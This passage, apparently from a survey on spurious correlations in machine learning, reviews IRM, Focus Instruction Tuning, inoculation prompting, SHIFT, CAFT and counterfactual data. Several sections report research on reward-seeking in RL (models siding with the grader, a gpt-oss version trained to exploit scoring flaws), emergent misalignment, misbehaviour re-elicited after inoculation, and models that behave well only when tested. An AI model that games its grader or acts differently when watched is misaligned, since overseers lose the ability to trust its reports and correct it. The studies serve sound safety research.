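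In a linear model, the weight on a feature multiplies every $s_j(e)$ equally and cancels out of the ratio. The ratio therefore depends only on how the feature's distribution changes between environments, not on its relation to the label. The test finds features that shift, and it is a test of causation only under the assumption that causal features don't shift. If hospitals differ in how much toxin their patients were exposed to, exposure will look spurious. Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

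The ratio can also fail to flag a spurious feature. In the two-bit data, half of the images have each colour at every print shop, so colour has a ratio of zero although its relation to the label varies. In the paper's opening example, a model predicts whether patients will return to hospital, with an accuracy of 88% where it was trained and 62% at a partner hospital. The model had learned to use the day of the week, because the original hospital's weekend triage concentrated the more severe cases. If both hospitals admit about the same share of their patients on each day, the distribution of days hardly shifts and the ratio would not flag this feature.

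In a test on bicycle rentals, the ratio recovered six of the eight features that the researchers counted as causal. They had divided the data by month into five environments, which left the averages for hour of the day and working days stable while the temperature moved by 6.2 to 9.4 °C. The ratio will therefore tend to flag temperature as spurious, although warm weather presumably does make people cycle. If they had divided the data by time of day, the ratio would have flagged the hour instead. The researchers advise users to check first that the supposed causal features have stable averages, which requires some idea of which features are causal.

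### When the unwanted feature never varies

Comparing environments can't reveal a problem with a feature that works equally well in all of them. In a well-known experiment, an agent trained on a video game in which it had to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right. Training on more levels, however different in other ways, would not have corrected this if the coin had stayed there.

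Something similar may happen when developers train language models by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The tasks may range from programming to mathematics, but all have a grader, so a model could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, whatever the developer intended. Researchers call this reward-seeking. By IRM's standard, reward-seeking is a very good strategy, because it predicts high scores in every environment.

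A trait can spread without being rewarded itself. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) rewarded only the quality of an action, but gave the actions another trait that was correlated with quality, much as grass is correlated with cows in photos. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

A post called *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In each environment, the expected reward is

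$$p\,s + (1-p)\,l,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the model reasons about its reward, $s$ its average score when it does and $l$ its average score when it relies on skills specific to that task. If $p$ is a logistic function of some internal quantity $\theta$, the expected reward changes with $\theta$ at the rate $p(1-p)(s-l)$. With $p$ at 1%, $s$ at 0.6 and $l$ at 0.4 (invented values), this is about 0.002, so a single environment barely encourages the habit. But if the habit transfers perfectly between environments, a hundred of them push it up a hundred times as hard, while each specific skill still improves only in its own environment.

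In this model, the lower the initial probability of reward-seeking, the more environments it needs to win. The relationship is roughly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales. The result assumes that reasoning about reward gives higher scores at the start and transfers at least as well as the specific skills. The post warns against taking the details too seriously.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. One reason to expect this is that the model practises such a strategy in every task, while it practises each specific skill less as the number of tasks grows. The researchers checked the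 framework on real training runs, but the claim about variety is a theoretical prediction.

There is direct evidence that reward-seeking can grow during training, though it doesn't isolate the effect of variety. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and another authority, such as the user or the developer, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference in how often the two copies used a given style shows whose preference the model follows.

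Later versions sided more with the grader, while the gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed small. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, it had to promise not to use a tool it needed to finish the task. To check the measurement, the researchers applied it to another model, gpt-oss-120b, in a version trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. That version favoured the grader by 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

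The pattern may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect.

If varied training does favour reward-seeking, the usual advice to add more environments, and more diverse ones, could make this problem worse. Dividing the tasks differently wouldn't help, because the model learns from the score, so pursuing the score looks right in every group of tasks. To expose this strategy, somebody has to find or create cases where the grader rewards the wrong thing, and they can recognize those cases only if they know what the task was meant to achieve.

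## Steering by features that a person names

A developer who already knows which feature a model should ignore can name it directly instead of inferring it by comparing environments. Some methods let a person describe the feature in words, either while training the model or while using it. Others let a person inspect the concepts inside a trained network and pick out the unwanted ones. None of these methods checks whether the person is right, so it matters who decides, when they decide and what happens if they are wrong.

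### Training a model to follow focus instructions

Anyone can write "ignore the genre" in a prompt, but the model may not comply. Lamb, Davies and colleagues developed Focus Instruction Tuning (FIT), which fine-tunes a model to follow such instructions. The user can name a feature to focus on, a feature to ignore, or both.

The designers first choose a core feature, which they assume fully predicts the label both in training and after a shift. They treat the other features on their list as spurious, and assign a label $y_s$ to each value $s$ that a spurious feature can take. The target answer in training, called the focus label, depends on the instruction:

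$$y_{\text{focus}} = \begin{cases} y & \text{no instruction, focus on core, or ignore spurious} \\ y_s & \text{focus on spurious} \end{cases}$$

Here $y$ is the true label. Training minimizes the average of

$$-\log p_\theta\big(y_{\text{focus}} \mid I,\, I_{\text{focus}},\, x\big),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the focus label, $x$ is the text, $I$ describes the task and $I_{\text{focus}}$ is the focus instruction. Each time a text comes up, the training program draws a focus instruction at random, and 5% of the time it gives none.

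Suppose the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the designers have assigned the label "follows" to travel writing. The first sentence might be "The museum closes on Mondays", from a travel guide, and the second "Visitors can enter on any day of the week".

| Instruction | Focus label |
|---|---|
| None | Contradicts |
| Focus on the logical relationship | Contradicts |
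| Ignore the genre | Contradicts |
| Focus on the genre | Follows |

If the model gives "contradicts" a probability of 70% and "follows" a probability of 20% regardless of the instruction, its loss is 0.36 in the first three cases and 1.61 in the last. Both losses can be small only if the model's answer depends on the instruction.

### Tests with genres and stereotypes

Lamb and colleagues ran an experiment with three genres, including travel writing. They assigned the label "neither" to fiction and "contradicts" to government documents. The sentence pairs came from MNLI, and the researchers selected them so that in training, a third of the pairs in each genre had that genre's assigned label. Because there were three labels, genre carried no information about the true label in training. The first of four test sets kept the same share, but the share was 90% in the second and 10% in the third.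 In the fourth, each genre went with a different label 90% of the time.

A second experiment used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social bias. In one question, a man and a woman are present at an engineering interview, and the model has to say who asked a technical question. The text contains the evidence, but a model might answer "the man" because of a stereotype. The core feature is the context in the question, and the spurious features are nine kinds of bias, such as gender or racial bias. When the instruction is to focus on a bias, the focus label is the stereotyped answer, which BBQ supplies. The researchers trained on six of the biases and kept three for testing.

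The score is focus accuracy, the share of answers that match the focus label. The table gives it in percent for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three language models in the experiments. The genre columns show averages over the four test sets. In the bias columns, the first figure is for the six biases used in training and the second is for the three held out.

| Method | Ignore genre | Focus on genre | Ignore bias | Focus on bias |
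|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 68.2 | 37.0 | 50.8 / 62.7 | 53.3 / 42.1 |
| Four examples in the prompt | 63.6 | 35.1 | 64.2 / 72.0 | 49.6 / 42.9 |
| Fine-tuning on focus labels, instructions left out | 72.0 | 55.2 | 85.2 / 91.0 | 40.3 / 31.7 |
| Fine-tuning on true labels | 87.9 | 35.2 | 99.9 / 98.9 | 24.8 / 24.4 |
| FIT | 86.5 | 92.9 | 99.6 / 97.9 | 94.3 / 83.2 |

FIT is much better than the alternatives at making a model use a spurious feature on request, but ordinary fine-tuning on true labels does as well or slightly better at producing the true answer. With another model, Vicuna 13B, ordinary fine-tuning scored 89.1% when told to ignore the genre, while FIT scored 78.1%. This comparison is in an appendix. The paper's main charts instead compare FIT with fine-tuning on focus labels without instructions, which is a weak baseline on this measure because it gives the model conflicting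 answers to the same text and no way to tell which one applies.

The genre experiment also didn't test whether FIT can remove a shortcut, because the training data contained none. FIT's advantage is that one model can switch between features. It could still do this when the researchers replaced their instructions with paraphrases written by ChatGPT, and focus accuracy barely changed.

The researchers also tested three genres that were not in the training data, including face-to-face conversation. FIT models kept a focus accuracy above 80% when told to ignore the genre or to focus on the logical relationship. They did badly when told to focus on the genre, as expected, because nobody had told them which labels went with the new genres. So to these models, "focus on the genre" means something like "look up the label that the designers assigned to this genre". A user might instead mean "use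 whatever the genre really reveals about the answer".

*FiLoRA* (2026) describes a later method in which instructions to emphasize or suppress certain features open or close separate pathways inside the model, each handling one type of feature. The correct answer stays the same under every instruction.

### Obedience and correctness

Focus accuracy measures how well a model follows the instruction. In the test set where only 10% of texts have the label assigned to their genre, a model that perfectly follows an instruction to focus on the genre has a focus accuracy of 100% and gets 10% of the true labels right. A model that ignores the instruction and always gives the true label has a focus accuracy of 10%.

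In another experiment, Lamb and colleagues had a language model work the word "pineapple" or "Bayesian" into short texts without changing the sentiment. They assigned the label "negative" to "pineapple" and "positive" to "Bayesian". After FIT, three models told to focus on the keyword gave the assigned answer at least 99.8% of the time. Nobody thinks that pineapples make a text negative, but the score only measures how often a model gives the assigned answer.

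The two measures coincide when the instruction is to focus on the core feature or ignore a spurious one, because the focus label is then the true label. This is because the designers decided beforehand which feature was core, and chose one that fully predicts the label. A high score therefore can't show that a user was right to give such an instruction. In the asthma case, a hospital could train a model to ignore asthma on request and measure how reliably the model does so, but still not know whether to make the request.

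The definition also causes problems when no feature fully predicts the label, as in the two-bit data. Suppose a designer names the digit as the core feature and applies FIT to these data as they stand. When the instruction is to ignore the colour, the target is the true label, and the colour predicts that label better than the digit does. Minimizing the loss would therefore teach the model to follow the colour when told to ignore it, and to give the same answers as when told to focus on it.

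To prevent this, the designer could select examples so that the colour matches the label only half the time, much as Lamb and colleagues did with the genres. That requires a record of each image's colour, the same kind of information that Group DRO needs. Lamb and colleagues describe such balancing as ideal but not strictly necessary, because FIT also worked on BBQ, where they did no balancing. However, in BBQ the context determines the answer, so a model that reads it correctly gains nothing from using the stereotype. In hospital records, where no feature predicts the label perfectly, a model might still gain from using the spurious feature.

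With FIT, people make the decision twice. Before training, the designers choose the list of features, the core feature and the assigned labels, which Lamb and colleagues regard as normal good practice rather than a limitation. The user then chooses an instruction for each case. The model will usually follow even a bad instruction. In the BBQ test, Llama gave the stereotyped answer on request 94.3% of the time for the biases it had trained on. The researchers acknowledge that somebody could misuse this, though they point out that biased fine-tuning already makes such misuse possible. A user can correct a mistake by changing the instruction, without retraining the model, but a mistake in the designers' list is harder to correct.

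### When the named features overlap

An instruction to ignore one feature and use another makes sense only if the two can come apart. Lamb and colleagues ran into this problem with HANS, a set of sentence pairs that other researchers wrote to catch models using three rules of thumb. Each rule treats the second sentence as following from the first, if

- all of its words appear in the first sentence (lexical overlap),
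- it is an unbroken stretch of the first sentence (subsequence), or
- it is a grammatical unit of the first sentence (constituent).

They trained Llama on lexical overlap and constituents, and kept subsequences for testing. Focus accuracy was high for the two training features but lower for subsequences. They say this is because the features are often more and less specific versions of each other. For example, all three apply if the first sentence is "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" and the second is "The actor slept".

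The assigned labels make the conflict worse. In this experiment, lexical overlap was paired with "follows" and constituents with "contradicts", so the sentences about the actor have opposite focus labels depending on which of the two features the instruction names. A model could memorize the labels for two features. But when an instruction mentions subsequences for the first time, the model has to distinguish them from two features present in the same sentence.

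People often name features that overlap with ones the model needs. For example, someone might tell a model to ignore which hospital an X-ray came from, but evidence of the hospital shows up in most regions of the image. To follow the instruction completely, the model would have to discard much of the image, including parts that show the lungs. The person probably meant a narrower feature, such as the hospital's marker, but didn't specify it.

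### Naming the unwanted trait during training

In inoculation prompting, the method used in the experiment with Spanish and capital letters, a developer names the unwanted trait in the training prompts, and users never have to mention it. Two groups, Tan et al. and Wichers, Ebtekar et al. (2025), worked on the idea at the same time, and both papers have the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

Wichers and colleagues tested whether naming a spurious correlation in the training prompts makes a model rely on it less. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a score of 3 or 4 and every other review had a score of 0, 1 or 2, while the test data reversed this pattern. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model lost a lot of accuracy on the reversed reviews. The researchers then added a line to the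 training prompts telling the model that reviews that mention ambiance have higher sentiment than others. The best wording of this line recovered most of the lost accuracy, and specific wordings worked better than vague ones.

They also tried lines that named the wrong feature. Telling the model that reviews about food, or about shoe size, had higher sentiment worked much less well. The method depended on somebody identifying the correlation with ambiance, even though it was in the data all along. The researchers list this as a limitation, because a developer has to know the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning starts.

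A fairly general description can be enough. Tan and colleagues found that the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour seen earlier in models fine-tuned on insecure code. It did so for three training sets, one of which contained only odd but harmless tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. But the line has to describe the trait in some way. For the insecure code, a line noting that the code often has subtle errors worked, while a similar line that mentioned only writing code did not.

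The harm from a mistake depends on what the developer gets wrong. Naming a trait that the data don't contain does little harm. Wichers and colleagues added inoculation lines to clean data and found no significant loss of performance on the tasks, although in one case the model became worse at following instructions in general. If the developer misses the real problem, the model still learns it. If the developer names a trait that users want, the method suppresses it anyway.

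Even a correct choice doesn't remove the trait completely. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models looked well behaved on standard tests but could misbehave when a prompt resembled the inoculation line, even if the prompt was harmless or had the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller but still present when the models trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning. Such training may be closer to practice at Anthropic, which, according to the paper, has used inoculation in reinforcement learning for its production models.

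Other follow-ups from 2026 support this account. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that prompts are most likely to bring back a suppressed behaviour when they put the model into an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training. Similarity of wording predicted this less well, so a developer can't find the dangerous prompts just by reading them. The evidence is correlational and comes from two behaviours in one family of models.

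*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaced an ordinary description with a specially created word. On one set of test questions, the misalignment score was 0.21 with a normal prompt and 0.51 with a prompt that mentioned a quarantine. Negating the inoculation line often still brought out the bad behaviour.

One practical difficulty is that a developer can describe the unwanted trait accurately and still get a weak result. The method works best when the line makes the original model show the trait, since the model then has less to learn from the examples. In the restaurant experiment, how strongly a line brought out the trait correlated at 0.90 with how well the line worked. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that lines meant to elicit harmful behaviour often failed to produce it, perhaps because the models refused.

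*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes giving the inoculation line only to training examples that mix the wanted and unwanted traits. Clean examples get other prompts, including some that negate the line. This is meant to reduce the range of prompts that bring the suppressed trait back, and to protect the wanted one. However, somebody has to sort the examples, so suppressing one trait requires a judgment about every item in the training set.

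### Recognizing a feature inside a classifier

In the methods described so far, a person has to describe the unwanted feature before seeing what the model learned. With SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues used on the biographies of professors and nurses, the person looks at the features after the classifier is trained and only needs to recognize the bad ones.

This requires components that a person can understand. Single neurons rarely qualify, because one neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. Marks and colleagues instead used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum,

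$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x}).$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a fixed direction, and $f_i$ is how active it is on the current text. The term $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is whatever the sum fails to capture. Training pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero, so that only a few directions are active at once, and many of them turn out to stand for something recognizable. The method then has four steps:

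1. Estimate how much each component affects the classifier's answers, and keep those with a large effect.
2. Have a person inspect each of these and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant ones to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier again on the same data with those components still switched off.

The first step is a causal question about the network. For a component $a$ and a measure $m$ of the classifier's error, its effect is

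$$m(x \mid \text{do}(a = 0)) - m(x),$$

the change in error when the researcher sets $a$ to zero and leaves the rest of the network to run as before. This is an intervention like the drug that held the patients' fever at its average, except that anyone with access to the network can carry it out, or estimate the result for many components at once. It can establish that the classifier relies on a component, but whether it should is left to the person in the second step.

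For the biographies, the person looked at the texts on which each component was most active and at the words it made more likely. One component, for example, promoted language associated with women. The table gives accuracies in percent on a balanced set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the gender of the biography's subject, so 50% means the classifier no longer followed gender. The worst group is whichever of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses had the lowest accuracy.

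| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then trained again | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 components chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The fourth row shows the result when the 55 components that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set were chosen automatically instead of by a person. The person did at least as well without the balanced set's labels. After the second round of training, the classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data, even though its own training data still contained only male professors and female nurses.

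The researchers also ran the experiment on a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, and judged 43 of 46 components irrelevant. Removing these eliminated the classifier's reliance on gender but also damaged it, leaving it at only 76.0% on profession. Retraining raised this to 95.0%. Removing randomly chosen components made almost no difference, so the result depended on the person's choices. When the researchers tried SHIFT with neurons, they could interpret almost none of them, so they couldn't judge which to remove and gave up.

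The inspector decides which components to remove after the classifier has learned its task. Leaving in a component that tracks gender preserves some of the bias, and removing one that tracks the profession lowers accuracy. Some components will be hard to judge. For example, a component that is active on text about looking after other people could represent nursing or a stereotype about women, and it would fit both equally well in training data where every nurse is a woman. The inspector can check how the component behaves on other texts, but may also have to decide whether a description of somebody as caring is fair evidence that they are a nurse.

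A language model can take over some of the inspection. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used one to filter the components that a version of SHIFT would remove. The language model judged most of them interpretable, and the scores before and after filtering correlated at 0.81. However, the selection of those components already used information about the spurious feature, so the list that the language model checked depended on someone else's choice of what to remove.

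### Removing concepts during fine-tuning

SHIFT edits a classifier after it has learned to use the unwanted feature. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* introduced a different method, Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), in 2025. CAFT blocks the feature during training, so the model has to fit the data another way. It is meant for cases where a developer can't collect examples of the bad behaviour, for instance because a model behaves well whenever somebody is testing it.

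The first step is to find candidate directions in the model's activity. CAFT can use sparse autoencoders for this, or principal component analysis (PCA), which here finds the directions in which ordinary fine-tuning changes the model's activity most. A researcher reads texts that score high or low on each direction and decides which ones represent unwanted concepts. Fine-tuning then starts again from the original model with those directions removed. If $\mathbf{v}_1, \dots, \mathbf{v}_k$ are the unwanted directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the activity $\mathbf{h}$ becomes

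$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i.$$

If the model's activity is (3, 4) in two dimensions and the unwanted direction lies along the first axis, removing that direction leaves (0, 4). During training, the model can't use the removed part to fit the data, and the corrections sent back through the network can't pass along that direction either. After training, the model runs with nothing removed.

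The researchers first tried CAFT on insecure code. Some of the directions they found were active on text about illegal activities, violence or secrets. With PCA, removing the directions they had picked cut misalignment by a factor of 18 in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and by a factor of 6 in a Mistral model with 24 billion, and both still learned to write insecure code. Training on fewer examples also reduces misalignment, but CAFT reduced it much more for the same amount of insecure code, so the models hadn't simply learned less. Directions that the researchers chose by reading the texts also worked better than random or top-ranked ones, so human judgment mattered here too.

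Two further tasks had a misleading cue in every training example. In one, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun, which always matched a stereotype about the person's profession. In the other, each prompt contained two questions on different topics, such as sports and sentiment, and the model had to learn to answer one and ignore the other. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models followed the wrong cue in the pronoun task and in most of the topic pairs. CAFT raised accuracy on test data where the cue was reversed from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, and it worked better with sparse autoencoders than with PCA on these tasks.

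The researcher determines which question the model learns to answer by choosing which topic's directions to remove. However, CAFT failed when one question was about subject-verb agreement and the other about pronouns. The researchers knew which question the model should ignore, but struggled to isolate directions for two such closely related grammatical ideas. Overlapping features caused similar trouble with HANS, where people could also tell the features apart more easily than the method could separate them.

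It isn't entirely clear why CAFT works. A commenter on the post objected that setting a direction to zero may push the model towards the unwanted behaviour or away from it, depending on the model's usual activity along that direction. In response, the researchers separately tested the removal's two effects, which are to change the model's activity and to block corrections during training. In one of the two models, changing only the activity worked nearly as well as full CAFT. In the other, it didn't reduce misalignment at all, but blocking only the corrections recovered most of the benefit. So even a developer who has identified the right concept can't yet predict exactly what removing it will do.

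In CAFT, the researcher decides which features are spurious after a trial round of fine-tuning or a look at the training data, before the final model is trained. The researcher can therefore inspect what the model would learn, but interpreting the directions takes a lot of manual work, and CAFT's developers found that automated interpretation was still less reliable. If researchers remove the wrong concept, they have to fine-tune again. If they choose the right concept but miss some of the directions that represent it, the model may still learn to use it. Even if they remove it completely, the model may fit the data with another unwanted feature that nobody looked for.

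## Whether the burden falls on people who lack the knowledge

Focus instructions, inoculation lines and edits to a model's internal activity all need a person to say which feature is unwanted. A critic could object that this leaves the hard part to people who can't do it. The charge is:

1. Whether a feature is spurious depends on what causes what and on where people will use the model.
2. A method that accepts somebody's specification of the features doesn't supply this knowledge.
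3. The people who write the specifications often don't have it either.
4. These methods therefore move the problem to somebody else instead of solving it.

The claim about causes and targets is right for features that are spurious because they are unstable, as the two-bit data and the asthma patients show, but wrong for features that people want to forbid. An employer can tell a model to ignore gender without knowing what gender causes, and the case for taking race out of the kidney equation was mostly about whether its use was acceptable. Even for unstable features, a person may not need much causal knowledge. A biologist who moves camera traps from a desert to a forest knows that the scenery will change, and that may be enough to justify telling a model to ignore it.

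A method that accepts a specification of which features are spurious doesn't supply the knowledge needed to write one. Lamb and colleagues, who developed Focus Instruction Tuning (FIT), simply assume a core feature that fully predicts the label. Invariant Risk Minimization has the same problem, since somebody has to choose the environments, and so does Group DRO, since somebody has to choose the groups. But the person who divides data into environments is usually a developer with records to consult and time to think, while a focus instruction may come from a user in the middle of a task.

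The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because moving a decision to someone who knows more is progress. A developer who has never worked in a hospital should be glad to let a doctor decide what to do about asthma. The charge is therefore serious mainly if the people who write specifications lack the knowledge, and there is some evidence on whether they do.

### Five replies from the developers of FIT

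In an appendix, Lamb and colleagues give five reasons why having to identify spurious features beforehand doesn't limit FIT in practice. One is that careful developers already look for misleading correlations before training a model. That is true, but it doesn't show that they find the right ones. Bell and Wang surveyed papers on spurious correlations and found that few of those that appealed to generalizability named a target distribution.

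Lamb and colleagues also say that regulators increasingly expect developers to identify problematic features. This gives developers a reason to look for them but doesn't help them tell a stable feature from an unstable one. The reply works better for legally forbidden features, because the law settles whether a model may use them. Even then, somebody has to decide what to do about permitted features that carry the same information, such as a first name that reveals gender.

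Another reply is that developers who discover a new feature after deployment can update the instruction without retraining the model. The experiments partly support this. FIT models ignored three kinds of social bias they had never trained on almost as reliably as the six they had trained on, although they did worse on a new feature that overlapped with familiar ones. But somebody has to notice the problem first. A hospital that wrongly sent asthma patients home might find out only when some of them died. If it instead admitted people who would have recovered at home, it might never find out, because they would recover in hospital too.

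The researchers add that users don't need a complete list of irrelevant features, because they can just say what to focus on. The paper's example is "focus on casual", presumably a slip for "causal". This works when the task has one obvious core feature, such as the logical relationship between two sentences. Predicting deaths from pneumonia has no such feature. A model told to focus on the causal features would have to work out which those are, and that is a different skill from obeying instructions about named features, which is what FIT trains.

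The remaining reply is that software can detect spurious features automatically and pass them to FIT. How much this helps depends on what the software can detect and whether it also classifies those features as spurious.

### How much a user has to know

For the two-bit data, we can calculate how sure a user must be before telling a model to ignore the colour. Assume the model obeys perfectly. If it ignores the colour and follows the digit, it is right 75% of the time. If it follows the colour, it is right 85% of the time as long as nothing changes, and 10% of the time if the colour reverses. Let $p$ be the chance of a reversal. The expected accuracy from following the colour is

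$$0.85(1-p) + 0.10p = 0.85 - 0.75p,$$

which equals 0.75 when

$$p = \frac{0.10}{0.75} = \frac{2}{15} \approx 13\%.$$

A user should tell the model to ignore the colour if they think the chance of a reversal is above 13%. A rough guess, such as one in five or one in ten, is enough to decide, so the user doesn't need a causal diagram or a precise estimate.

The threshold varies a lot between problems. In the toxin example, the rule that uses both exposure and fever has an error of about 0.91, or 18.3 if the hospital introduces the fever drug, while the rule that uses exposure alone has an error of 10 in both cases. By the same calculation, the break-even chance is 11/21, or about 52%, so a developer should drop the fever reading only if the hospital is more likely than not to introduce the drug. The threshold also depends on how much people mind the worst outcome. If a user of the two-bit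 model counts each point of accuracy lost in a reversal five times as heavily as a point lost when nothing changes, the threshold falls from 13% to about 3%.

These figures assume that only the colour can reverse. If the digit reverses instead, a user who told the model to ignore the colour gets 10% right, where leaving the model alone would have given 85%. Let $q$ be the chance that the digit reverses. Ignoring the colour is then worthwhile only if

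$$p > \frac{2}{15} + \frac{13}{15}\,q.$$

If the digit has a 10% chance of reversing, the threshold for the colour rises from 13% to 22%. If the user thinks both features are equally likely to reverse, ignoring the colour is never better, however high that chance is. So a vague worry that something in the data will change is no reason to prefer the digit.

A user who is sure that exactly one of the two features will reverse only has to guess which one slightly better than chance. If each feature is equally likely to reverse and the user picks the right one with probability $r$, the expected accuracy is $0.10 + 0.70r$. Leaving the model to follow the colour gives 0.475, so the instruction helps once $r$ is above about 54%. If neither feature reverses, a user who is equally likely to name either one loses five points on average.

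The knowledge needed for this calculation is usually split between the developer and the user. The 85% and the 75% come from the training data, which the developer has and the user has probably never seen. The chance of a reversal depends on where people will use the model, which the user may know much better. A user or developer who writes an instruction alone is therefore missing half of the information.

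### Editors who never had to name the feature

People can sometimes correctly indicate which features are spurious without naming them. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, $0.65 per revision to turn positive film reviews into negative ones, or the reverse, without making unnecessary changes. Each revision took about five minutes.

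In the original reviews, the word "romantic" was associated with positive ratings and "horror" with negative ones. The workers left such words unchanged, so each appeared under both labels in the combined data and stopped being predictive. A simple linear classifier trained on 3,400 original reviews classified 85.1% of other original reviews correctly, but only 54.3% of rewritten ones. When half of the training reviews were rewritten versions of the other half, its accuracy was 83.7% on original reviews and 87.3% on rewritten ones. These last two figures slightly overstate the method's benefit, because the same process produced the training and test rewrites. But models trained on the combined data also did better in nearly all comparisons on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts. On the Amazon reviews, for instance, the language model BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1%.

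These workers needed to know what makes a review positive, which most readers know. Nobody asked them whether genre was spurious or what the target distribution was. Ordinary people therefore have the knowledge that tasks like this require. They are more likely to lack it for chest X-rays, since few people could alter one to show a healthy lung without changing anything else.

Each rewrite shows only part of what its editor knows. The researchers gave every review to two workers and compared the places they changed. On average, both workers changed 25.5% of the places that either changed, and the share fell from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest. There are many ways to turn praise into criticism, so the workers may have agreed about sentiment even when they changed different places.

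*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) shows that such partial edits can make a useful feature look spurious if no editor changed it. For example, given a picture of two children eating pizza, an editor might make the sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" then appears in both the true sentence and the false one, so it appears useless for telling them apart, even though changing it to "three" would also have made the sentence false.

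A linear model can provably end up further from the ideal stable predictor after training on edits than after training on none. This can happen if the total squared strength of the stable features is 1 and the editors change only features that account for less than about 0.77 of it. In an experiment with 1,400 sentence pairs, a model trained on edits that only inserted words got 79.3% right on new edits of that kind. On edits that changed a negation, it got 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for a model trained on ordinary pairs. The crowd workers' edits also strengthened two shortcuts already in the original data, based on negation and on words the two sentences share.

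An instruction to focus on one feature carries the same risk. Some of FIT's instructions tell the model to consider only the named feature. A user who names one good reason for an answer may not realize that they are also telling the model to ignore other good reasons.

### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

A person can only name a feature they have thought of. Developers often hope that explanations of a model's answers will reveal features they haven't thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting shortcuts in image models, using a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on a shortcut if adding it to an image moved the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time.

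They then showed 200 people the output of models that recognize dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw only the predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

- a map of the parts of the image that mattered most,
- a measure of how much the answer depended on a concept such as stripes, or
- the training images with the most influence on the answer.

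The participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use. None of the explanations helped them detect a faulty model when the researchers had not told them about possible shortcuts. When the researchers had, only the concept-based measure helped, and only for shortcuts visible in the image. Separate measurements showed that the maps could also suggest a shortcut in models that didn't use one.

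This is the best evidence for the charge, because it concerns people with some relevant experience doing nearly the task that FIT requires before someone writes an instruction. It doesn't show that detection is impossible. *Post hoc Explanations* tested three kinds of explanation on images, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts after all. The person who inspected the biography classifier's components also removed its reliance on gender, though the researchers had built the confusion between gender and profession into the data themselves. Even with a perfect detector, someone would still have to decide whether a signal is spurious, which Adebayo and colleagues say ultimately takes domain expertise.

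### What experts put in their causal diagrams

Even when domain experts decide which features are spurious, it is hard to find out how reliable their causal judgements are. Medical researchers often record such judgements in a directed acyclic graph, a causal diagram whose arrows never form a loop. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* examined 72 of these diagrams. For 50 of them, the researchers didn't say what supported the arrows. For 11 they cited published evidence, and for another 11 they reported that experts had been involved. Good experts may well have drawn many of these diagrams, but readers can't tell which. In 39 cases, the variables that the analysis adjusted for didn't match those that the diagram implied. Some analyses left variables out, mostly because data were missing, and others added extra ones.

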